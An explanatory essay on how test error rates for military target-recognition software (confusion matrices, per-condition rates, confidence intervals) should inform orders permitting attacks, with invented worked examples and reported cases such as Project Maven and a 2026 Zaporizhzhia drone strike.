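# Turning target-recognition error rates into permissions to attack

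## Test reports, orders, and the staff work between them

Target recognition means sorting the objects in a sensor's view into classes such as tank, missile launcher or civilian truck. For most of its history, trained people did this by studying images, but armed forces now give part of the work to software called a recognizer. A recognizer takes in data from a camera, thermal imager or radar, picks out objects and assigns each one to a class. When the class is one the force is looking for, the output is called a declaration. A declaration may appear on a screen for an operator to consider, or it may trigger an attack with no further human step. Somebody in command has to decide beforehand what a declaration may lead to. The main evidence for that decision is a test report consisting largely of error rates, but the resulting order usually doesn't include any error rates.

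### Two errors and how testers count them

A recognizer can make a false declaration, such as identifying a farmer's fuel truck as a tank. It can also miss a target, such as a tank under camouflage netting that it identifies as a truck or doesn't detect at all. Most recognizers compute a score for each object and declare a target only when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false declarations but causes more misses, so the error rates measured in a test apply only to the threshold used in that test.

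To measure the errors, testers drive known vehicles past the sensor (or feed the software recordings of them) and count. The detection rate is the share of real targets, in a stated condition, that the recognizer declares to be targets. The false declaration rate is the share of non-target objects, in a stated condition, that it declares to be targets. The condition matters because distance, weather, the type of sensor and clutter (everything else in the picture: trees, walls, other vehicles) all affect the result. Testers therefore break the results into test cells. Each cell is one combination of conditions, such as long range with heavy clutter, and has its own error rates. One entry might look like this, with invented numbers:

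> In a test with a thermal camera at 2 km in light clutter, the system declared 184 of 200 tanks to be targets, a detection rate of 92% (95% confidence interval 87% to 95%). It also declared 10 of 500 civilian trucks to be targets, a false declaration rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 1% to 4%).

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which testers compute from the data by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The invented test included only 500 trucks, too few to tell whether the true rate is 1.5% or 3%. At 3%, twice as many trucks would come under fire as at 1.5%.

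The entry gives the rate at which the recognizer declares a truck to be a tank. A commander who receives a tank declaration needs to know the probability that the object really is a tank. That probability depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the proportion of real targets among the objects the recognizer will meet in an operation. On a road with no tanks, for example, every tank declaration is wrong, however well the recognizer did in the test. Testers choose how many tanks and trucks to present on the range, but the enemy and the local population determine the mix in the field.

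### Orders and the law behind them

Rules of engagement are directives that state when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. Governments and senior commanders issue them, legal advisers help to draft them, and a mission order then narrows them to a given day and place. Forces keep many of the real ones secret. An invented rule in the usual manner:

> Units may attack enemy tanks east of the river after positive identification.

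A gunner can remember this order under fire, which is part of its purpose. It does not mention range, clutter or confidence intervals. If the commander adds that a recognizer's declaration is enough to identify a tank, the order becomes a yes-or-no permission, which allows or forbids attack based on a declaration without reference to error rates. Other kinds of permission include more of the test report. A conditional permission allows attack only while listed, checkable conditions hold, for instance a range under 2 km and no heavy clutter. A graded permission has more than two outcomes, such as attack, refer to a person, or hold.

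Positive identification is the required degree of certainty, usually expressed in words, that an object is a lawful target. American rules have often worded it as "reasonable certainty". The phrase rests on legal duties set out most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified. Forces may direct attacks only at military objectives. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose. None of these duties has a percentage attached, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt they allow.

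The classes in a test report also match legal categories poorly. If a recognizer declares an enemy army truck to be a tank, testers will score a false declaration, though the truck may well be a lawful target. If it declares a real tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands, testers will score a success, though firing on that crew would be unlawful. The 2012 edition of the main American policy on autonomous weapons treated an "unintended engagement" as a failure. The research organisation FAS quoted its definition as covering damage to people or objects that human operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent would allow. A tester would therefore need to see the order before counting such failures.

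### Who decides that a number is good enough

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles that are distinct in principle. Testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. The paper covers agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a chain of steps, and excludes classical machine learning. Its findings on test methods therefore do not automatically apply to a recognizer, but the division of roles does because nothing in it is specific to agents.

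Evaluation against stated criteria leaves a gap between the test report and the order, because somebody first has to state the criteria. The engineer behind the invented entry can vouch for 2% at 2 km, but has neither the information nor the authority to decide whether 2% is tolerable. That depends on who else uses the road, what the attack is for and what happens if a tank gets through. The commander has both the information and the authority, but may never have seen the table of cells. Richard and colleagues describe justified confidence as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them, and write that without the argument, claims and evidence give only the appearance of assurance. Here the test report is the evidence, and the order rests on an unstated claim that a declaration is reliable enough to justify firing.

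Operations officers, analysts and legal advisers do the reasoning that leads from a test report to an order. They have to find the test cells that resemble the coming operation, and decide what to do where none does. They also have to choose between the measured error rate and the pessimistic end of its interval. They need an estimate of how many trucks and tanks the recognizer will encounter to work out how many wrong attacks to expect. Someone with authority must then accept or reject that number, and someone must write the decision as an order that a tired operator will read correctly.

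Approval to field a weapon is also separate from permission to attack with it, although both may draw on the same tests. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, so that operators can use a system while the longer paperwork continues. The department added that the memo does not change existing rules on operational use. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a reissue of the memo in November. A unit could thus receive a weapon under a conditional approval but fire it under an order without those conditions, unless someone adds them to the order.

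### American policy at the end of 2026

The governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not cover unarmed platforms. On a plain reading, it also does not cover a recognizer on an unarmed surveillance drone when a person passes its declarations to an artillery battery, even though its errors can also kill people.

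The Department of Defense requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials. Together with training and established procedures, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also provide confidence that it will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other environmental and operational limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions, and that it will otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input. Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

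"Confidence" here has no statistical meaning, such as a 95% confidence level, and the policy section sets no maximum error rate. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 edition, pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the earlier wording was "ensure", a stricter demand, and that the limit on area was new. He also noted that the under secretary for research and engineering now has the task of overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. Those thresholds would help establish how reliable such a weapon must be to win approval, but a commander would still not know from them which cells of a given test report justify an attack on a given road.

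Anyone who authorizes or directs the use of these weapons, or operates them, must take appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement, the law of war, applicable treaties and the weapon's safety rules. Operators must have an interface that they can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though some, including certain supervised defensive systems, are exempt. A modified version needs a new review if its intended targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. A staff that wants to extend a permission from tanks in open desert to trucks in a town may therefore lack the authority to do so without a new review.

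The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, but gives no figure for it. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask, among other things, what would offset the risk if the revised directive shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

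The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and as far as public reporting shows, no new edition had appeared by early December. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the timetable for a new drone command and mentioned no revised directive. That is weak evidence, since the department does not announce everything it approves. Anyone drafting a permission should check for a successor before relying on the 2023 text. The text's vocabulary is also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

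Congress may also write the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would do this. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined, and that the bill's passage through the full Congress was uncertain. Two of its provisions bear directly on error rates. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would have to collect failures and near misses in one repository. Staffs could then compare a recognizer's performance in the field with its performance on the range.

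It is unclear whether anyone makes that comparison now. The directive provides for monitoring so that officials notice when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for new tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, whose uses include automatic target identification. Three did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

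Targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces choose what to fire at, changed in April 2026, but the new text was not published. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried Bloomberg's account. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates them. The chapter is a forecast and does not give permission to attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine also cautions against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use.

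### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

In some attacks, software already selects the object to hit. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Digital Trends, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that human operators had programmed the drone to fly towards a gas station and that its onboard AI then selected the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. Investigators recovered an Nvidia computer from the wreck, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which types of object the system had been trained to recognize and attack. In effect that list was an order to attack, because whoever loaded it had decided before launch that a match was enough. An expert cited by the Times called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI killing civilians.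 Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister told the Times that those tests had killed no civilians.

The drone failed to reach the object it had selected and exploded nearby. Nothing in the account suggests that the software misclassified the object. Even a perfectly measured false declaration rate would not have included these deaths, because it covers how software classifies objects, not where the warhead explodes.

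## Error rates by condition, and what an average hides

### Reading a confusion matrix

Testers usually show classification errors in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the recognizer can assign. Each entry counts how often an object of the row's class received the column's label. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, listed the matrix, the probability of detection and the false alarm rate as the usual measures of automatic target recognition (ATR).

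Suppose a force flies a drone with a thermal camera and a recognizer that looks for two types of enemy tank, an older and a newer one. The drone, the recognizer and every number attached to them are invented. At short range over open ground, testers showed the recognizer 200 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles:

| True class (invented data) | Declared older tank | Declared newer tank | Labelled truck | Labelled bus | Not reported | Total |
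|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tank | 78 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| Newer tank | 9 | 81 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 100 |
| Civilian truck | 1 | 0 | 280 | 12 | 7 | 300 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 9 | 88 | 2 | 100 |

The recognizer labeled 527 of the 600 objects correctly, an accuracy of 88%. Most of the 73 errors would make no difference to an attack. The recognizer put 21 tanks in the wrong tank class, but if the order covers both types, the force may attack them under either label. It also mixed up 21 trucks and buses and failed to report nine others, but nobody would fire at any of those. The remaining errors were 20 missed tanks, which may go on to kill soldiers on the drone's own side, and two civilian vehicles labeled as tanks.

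Accuracy counts all 73 errors equally, so it can rise while the recognizer becomes more dangerous. A second version could handle tanks exactly as before, mistake eight civilian vehicles for tanks, and label the other 392 correctly, never confusing a truck with a bus. Its accuracy would be 551 of 600, or 92%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose this second version, even though it would expose four times as many civilian vehicles to attack.

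How much an error matters also depends on which targets the attack order covers. If an ally drives the newer tank and the order covers only the older one, forces would attack friendly crews in the nine newer tanks that the recognizer misclassified as older ones. The matrix also doesn't show how many people are inside each vehicle, so a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a truck with one driver.

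Readers can also confuse rows with columns. The row for buses shows that the recognizer declared 1 in 100 buses to be tanks. The two tank columns together contain 182 declarations, of which 180, or 99%, were right. The 99% is the probability that a tank declaration is right, but only where there is one tank for every two civilian vehicles, as in the test.

Test results can easily leave out the "not reported" column. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition, describes the basic design as a detector that picks out suspicious spots in the image, followed by a classifier that rejects clutter and assigns a class. Testers can measure the two stages separately. If they score only the classifier, they leave out the 13 tanks that the invented recognizer never reported, and its detection rate rises from 90% (180 of 200) to 96% (180 of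 187).

Scoring rules can exclude more tanks from the detection rate. According to the same chapter, testers may excuse a recognizer for missing a target that is out of range, mostly hidden, under camouflage netting or impossible to make out by eye. This is reasonable, since a buyer who specified performance against visible tanks shouldn't fail a product for missing others. But an enemy who expects drones will use netting, so readers need to know which tanks the testers left out before applying the detection rate to that enemy.

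False alarms raise a similar problem. The chapter defines a clutter object as a non-target with characteristics similar to a target's, such as a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees. A false declaration rate for civilian vehicles doesn't cover either of these, but the drone might still fire at a hot patch while someone is standing next to it.

### Which conditions testers vary

Testers call everything that might affect a recognizer's performance its operating conditions. *Definitions and Performance Measures* groups them by target, sensor, environment, the recognizer's own settings, and interactions such as a vehicle parked against a tree line. Test images that share some of these conditions form a test cell, which the chapter calls a bin. Even simple terms such as day and night need clear definitions, according to the chapter. Without them, an operator at dusk may not know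 which cell applies.

A target's appearance can vary in many ways. Dudgeon, writing about radar images, noted that a tank looks different from each side and that its turret turns. Crews open hatches and attach fuel drums, toolboxes or towing cables. Trucks may be loaded or empty, with or without a canvas roof, and any vehicle may be half hidden or close to a building. The background varies even more, and it can contain objects for which the recognizer has no model. Dudgeon considered the problem largely solvable when the targets look as expected against an even background. Towns contain many man-made objects, and he rated recognition in such surroundings as much harder.

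The historical model for testing across such changes is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran with the Air Force in the 1990s. It used synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected as the aircraft moves. The best-known public data set contains ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, an army truck and a bulldozer. Under standard operating conditions, researchers train the recognizer on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees, with the vehicles in much the same state. Extended operating conditions involve larger changes, such as a view from 30 degrees, a different version of the tank, or different equipment on its hull.

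Researchers routinely report accuracy above 95% on MSTAR under the standard conditions, and the extended conditions are generally harder. Even the high scores would be little help to someone drafting a permission to attack. The ten vehicle types include no buses or passenger cars, so an error usually means that the software mistook one military vehicle for another. The standard test also uses small images with a vehicle already in the middle, so it measures how well software labels a vehicle but not how well it finds one in a wide scene, which is harder.

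Radar and software have changed since then, but recognizers still depend on familiar conditions. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, warned that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in environments consistent with their training, and that today's algorithms cannot dependably generalize. Military operations often expose recognizers to what MSTAR would class as extended conditions, but ones that no tester chose.

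Testers can't cover every combination of conditions. Three ranges, three levels of clutter, three kinds of weather, day and night, and eight directions a vehicle might face already make 432 combinations, or cells. At 100 civilian vehicles per cell, that would take 43,200 observations, even without varying details such as open hatches or camouflage nets. Testers therefore merge cells, and the error rate for a merged cell is an average over whatever mix of conditions they happened to test.

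### Four cells and one pooled rate

The testers of the invented recognizer divided the test conditions into four cells, by range and clutter. Short range means up to 2 km, and long range means 2 to 4 km. An object is in clutter if trees, walls or other vehicles are within 20 metres of it. The matrix above is for cell A. "Target" here means either type of tank.

| Test cell (invented data) | Conditions | Civilian vehicles shown | Declared targets | False declaration rate | Detection rate |
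|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short range, open ground | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 90% |
| B | Short range, clutter | 150 | 3 | 2% | 80% |
| C | Long range, open ground | 200 | 4 | 2% | 85% |
| D | Long range, clutter | 30 | 3 | 10% | 60% |
| All four together | | 780 | 12 | 1.5% | |

A summary page would probably give the last row: 12 false declarations among 780 civilian vehicles, a pooled false declaration rate of 1.5%. The arithmetic is correct. However, 400 of the 780 vehicles, or 51%, were in the easiest cell, and only 30, or 4%, were in the hardest. The pooled rate is an average of the four rates in which each cell counts in proportion to the number of vehicles the testers showed in it:

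> (0.51 × 0.5%) + (0.19 × 2%) + (0.26 × 2%) + (0.04 × 10%) ≈ 1.5%

Now suppose that the force wants to use the drone over a valley with a market town in it. Staff officers study earlier drone footage and estimate where the recognizer will meet civilian vehicles: 10% in the conditions of cell A, 20% in B, 20% in C and 50% in D. They keep the four measured rates and replace the testers' proportions with their own:

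> (0.10 × 0.5%) + (0.20 × 2%) + (0.20 × 2%) + (0.50 × 10%) = 0.05% + 0.4% + 0.4% + 5% = 5.85%

Of every 1,000 civilian vehicles the drone observes in the valley, the force should expect the recognizer to declare 58 or 59 to be tanks, not the 15 that the pooled rate implies. The difference comes entirely from the mix of conditions, since the recognizer, its threshold and its performance in each cell are the same in both calculations. The pooled rate reflects the mix on the test range, and it applies to an operation only if the operation has a similar mix.

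Cell D contributes 5 of the 5.85 percentage points, so about 85% of the expected false declarations come from the conditions that the testers examined least. The 10% rate for D is based on only three errors among 30 vehicles, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. The staff's estimate of the mix is also uncertain, and each further tenth of the traffic that falls in D instead of A adds 0.95 percentage points to the expected rate.

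If tanks appeared in the same proportions as the civilian vehicles, the detection rate would also be worse, at 72% compared with 90% in cell A. But there is no reason to expect the same proportions. Civilian drivers stay on roads, while tank crews who know about drones park under trees. If four in five tanks stood in long-range clutter and the rest at short range in the open, the detection rate would fall to 66%. The staff therefore need separate proportions for civilian vehicles and tanks.

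The simple average of the four cells, 3.6%, is the overall error rate if a quarter of the traffic falls in each cell. With other mixes, the same four rates can produce any overall rate from 0.5% to 10%.

Pooled rates can also reverse a comparison between two products. Imagine a rival recognizer with half the false declaration rate in every cell: 0.25%, 1%, 1% and 5%. If its makers test it with the valley's mix of conditions, its pooled rate is 2.9%. On a summary page it looks almost twice as bad as the first recognizer, at 1.5%, even though its error rate is half as high under any given condition.

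The mix of test conditions can lower a pooled error rate even when nobody cheats. Open ground at short range is easy to arrange, so tests tend to contain a lot of it. If testers had shown the first recognizer another 400 vehicles in cell A and recorded two more false declarations, its pooled rate would have dropped from 1.5% to 1.2% with no improvement to the software. According to the textbook chapter, competitive tests are never perfectly fair, partly because one developer may have influence over the test site, the set of targets or the test plan. That developer could lower a pooled rate by adding easy cases, without changing any results.

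An overall error rate can still be worth publishing because purchasing offices need to rank competing products and set a pass-or-fail threshold in contracts. It works reasonably well for this if every product is tested under the same mix of conditions and the report states that mix. It becomes dangerous when someone copies it into the staff work for an attack, where the mix is different and the decision is no longer which product to buy.

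The rate for a single cell is also an average, and it can hide differences between types of vehicle. Suppose the 30 vehicles in cell D were 20 trucks and 10 buses, and all three false declarations were buses. The rate for the cell is still 10%, but the rate for buses is 30% and the rate for trucks is zero. A force that relied on the cell's rate when planning to watch a bus route at long range would badly underestimate the danger. A useful report therefore includes a confusion matrix for each cell as well as one for the whole test.

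### Project Maven and the Air Force test of 2021

Published accuracy figures for real military recognizers are seldom broken down by condition. The best-known figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video and later expanded into a targeting platform. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time.

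The figure for snow is less certain. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, wrote that Maven could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% of the time in snow. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, also listed snow as a hindrance, but gave its figure of below 30% for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The snow version is more plausible because the newsletter says the training data emphasized deserts and the success rate dropped elsewhere. All these accounts are second-hand, so they support the rough conclusion that accuracy fell by about half in bad conditions, but they don't establish 30% as a measured rate for snow.

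Even the firmer figure of 60% doesn't show how often Maven mistook a bus for a tank, which an order would need to take into account. The figure is a share of real tanks, from the tank row of a confusion matrix, so it is closer to a detection rate. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to recognize, so a fair comparison with human analysts would need their rate in snow as well as Maven's.

Special operators in Somalia were among Maven's first users. Kraus (2026) wrote in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, that more than half of the software's detections were incorrect. This figure is a share of detections, so it belongs to a column of the matrix and depends on how many real objects of interest there were to find. The 60% from the later tests measures something different, so comparing the two would not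 show whether the software had improved.

Maven's developers also kept changing the software. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the algorithms were not very good when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because they weren't adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. American staff collected more satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy*, an article about the book, says that tanks with their turrets blown off also caused trouble. A matrix from before the retraining would describe software that the staff had since replaced.

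By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations of possible targets to Ukraine. According to Kraus, it shared 267 with Maven's help on its busiest day. That count is good evidence that soldiers found the system useful, but it doesn't measure the system's error rate.

Moving the software onto a drone has proved harder. In the same March 2026 interview, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the US is developing. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms and trained them on images of Chinese ships, and in demonstrations they could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. She attributed much of the disappointment to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone. Occasional recognition may be enough for a demonstration, but a staff officer can't weight the results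 by condition without a separate error rate for each one.

An Air Force experiment shows how far a recognizer's performance can fall when conditions change. The experimental recognizer performed well at first, on images from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One reported his 2021 remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

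The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the fall. Finding out would require changing one condition at a time. Simpson's account, as reported, also gives no number of images and no exact figure for the first condition. It is a general's recollection of a test, which is too little to treat 25% as a measured error rate. A fall that large is hard to attribute to chance, though, and Simpson blamed the training data. According to the article, armed forces often have plenty of images from one angle, such as overhead, but very few from others because they never needed them before.

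Simpson worried more that the recognizer's own confidence was about 90% while it was right about 25% of the time. The software computes this confidence score from patterns in its training data, so the score can stay high when the scene no longer resembles that data. People can easily mistake it for a measured success rate. An order allowing attack whenever the score passed 80%, for example, could have let through most of the wrong declarations in that experiment.

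## How far the test numbers can be trusted

The invented recognizer's false declaration rate of 10% in cell D, at long range in clutter, comes from three errors among 30 civilian vehicles. A recognizer with a true rate of 5% would make exactly three errors in 13% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 20% would in 8%. Thirty vehicles are too few to tell these two recognizers apart, although the second would endanger four times as many civilians as the first.

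### Exact intervals for the four cells

Testers can calculate which true error rates are consistent with a test result. A common method is the exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. To find the upper limit for cell D, the tester raises the assumed true rate until a test of 30 vehicles would produce three or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, which happens at 26.5%. To find the lower limit, the tester reduces the assumed rate until three or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, which happens at 2.1%. The two limits are usually at unequal distances from the measured rate. *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of four defects in a sample of 20 items. The measured rate is 20%, and the 90% interval runs from 7% to 40%.

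| Test cell (invented data) | False declarations | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short range, open ground | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.06% to 1.8% |
| B: short range, clutter | 3 of 150 | 2% | 0.4% to 5.7% |
| C: long range, open ground | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| D: long range, clutter | 3 of 30 | 10% | 2.1% to 26.5% |

Cell A has the narrowest interval in absolute terms, at less than two percentage points, but the widest relative to its rate. The top of the interval is 30 times the bottom, compared with about 13 times in cell D. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for defining the margin of error relative to the size of the rate. That suits a buyer who wants to know whether one recognizer is twice as safe as another. A commander probably cares more about the absolute width, which is about 17 vehicles in every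 1,000 in cell A and 244 in cell D.

The uncertainty in cell D carries over to the estimate of 5.85% for the valley. If the other three cells stay at their measured rates, moving D's rate from the bottom of its interval to the top raises the valley estimate from 1.9% to 14.1%. A staff officer who reports only "about 6%" leaves out this range.

Some test reports use a simpler formula from introductory textbooks, which adds a margin to the measured rate and subtracts the same margin from it:

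> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of trials. For cell D, the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 20.7%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is almost six percentage points below the exact one. For a test with no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the test had proved the recognizer perfect. Higdon's 2001 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, described the formula as part of current practice. In an example in the thesis, the formula gave an interval from 93% to 102% for a detection rate.

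More trials do not reliably make the textbook confidence interval more trustworthy. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true rate when it is supposed to do so 95% of the time. For a true error rate of 0.5%, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one error, which are about 15% of tests at this rate. With 591 trials, these tests give an interval that ends just above 0.5%, but with 592 the interval ends just below it and misses the true rate.

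The exact method's coverage never falls below 95%, but its intervals are somewhat wider than necessary as a result. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra width and the extra trials. Brown and colleagues recommend other methods, including Wilson's for samples of 40 or fewer. For cell D, Wilson's method gives 3.5% to 25.6%. Either interval is adequate for drafting a permission, and the exact one is more cautious. The report should name the method, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the interval came from the textbook formula.

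### What an error-free test proves

If the recognizer had made no errors on the 30 vehicles in cell D, the test would rule out only false declaration rates above 9.5%, with 95% confidence. A summary showing just the measured rate of 0% might lead readers to think the problem was solved. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors on 30 vehicles is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. This is a one-sided limit, with all 5% of the allowed risk at the upper end, because no rate can be below zero.

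The same calculation shows how many trials a low rate requires. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need enough vehicles that a recognizer with a rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record:

> 0.99²⁹⁸ = 5.004%, which is just too high
>
> 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%, which is low enough

So the test needs 299 vehicles and no errors. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials approximates the upper limit on the error rate, and 3/299 is about 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free trials. If the recognizer makes one error, the requirement for 1% rises from 299 vehicles to 473. Even cell A, with two errors in 400 vehicles and so a measured rate of 0.5%, doesn't show a rate below 1%, because two errors are too many for a test of that size.

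Good recognizers can also fail this standard. A recognizer with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers who want to pass such a recognizer more often have to plan a larger test that allows some errors. They can't rerun the small test until it produces no errors, because a bad recognizer would eventually pass that way too.

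### Why thorough testing of every cell is out of reach

Four cells are few. Suppose that a force wants error rates for five classes of object, at four ranges, with three sensors and four levels of clutter:

> 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells
>
> 240 cells × 299 error-free trials = 71,760 trials

At 100 trials a day, that takes almost two years. By then the developer will have changed the software, probably several times.

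With fewer trials per cell, chance has more influence on which cells look safe. Suppose the recognizer has a true error rate of 2% in all 240 cells and testers show it 100 civilian vehicles in each. It will make no errors in about 32 cells. If the staff then permit attacks only in those cells, they will believe they have chosen the safest conditions, when all 240 are equally dangerous. Testing the chosen cells again with new vehicles would reveal the mistake.

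A large table of confidence intervals has a similar problem. Each 95% interval can miss the true rate 5% of the time, so a table of 240 could contain about a dozen that miss, and nobody would know which. Higdon noted that the combined confidence for his table of only eight intervals was below 67%, so he widened each one until he could be 95% confident that all eight contained their true rates. A permission that relies on several intervals at once needs the same correction, because it goes wrong if any of those intervals misses.

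### Fitting one formula to all the cells

Testers can save trials by fitting a single formula to the results from every cell, so that vehicles seen in one condition help to estimate the rate in another. Logistic regression is the standard tool for results that are either right or wrong. It works with odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate, and in its simplest form each condition multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In Higdon's example, tripling the odds of detection raises a 50% rate to 75%, but a 10% rate only to 25%.

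Applied to the invented example, the method can predict the false declaration rate in cell D without any data from D. Moving from open ground to clutter at short range (A to B) raises the rate from 0.5% to 2%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.06. Moving from short to long range on open ground (A to C) does the same. If the two factors simply multiply, the odds in D are:

> 0.00503 × 4.06 × 4.06 = 0.083, a false declaration rate of 7.7%

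Another analyst might assume instead that the increases add up. Clutter and range each add 1.5 percentage points, so the rate in D would be 3.5%. The measured rate in D is 10%, but its interval of 2.1% to 26.5% includes both 3.5% and 7.7%. The test therefore cannot show which assumption is right, and the choice depends on the analyst's view of how range and clutter combine.

Regression does not help much here either. Fitted to all four cells, the multiplying formula gives about 9% for D, with an interval of roughly 3.5% to 23%. This interval is only slightly narrower than the one from D's own 30 vehicles, because the whole test contains just 12 false declarations. Regression is more useful when many cells share the same few factors.

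Two conditions that cause little trouble separately may make recognition unreliable together, because each can reduce the number of pixels on the target. Dudgeon, writing mainly about radar, said that reliable recognition usually needs at least 50 to 100 pixels on the target. If a thermal camera puts 480 pixels on a tank in full view at 2 km, the tank fills 240 when half hidden by a wall, and 120 when in full view at 4 km. Half hidden at 4 km, it fills 60, which may be too few, and testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

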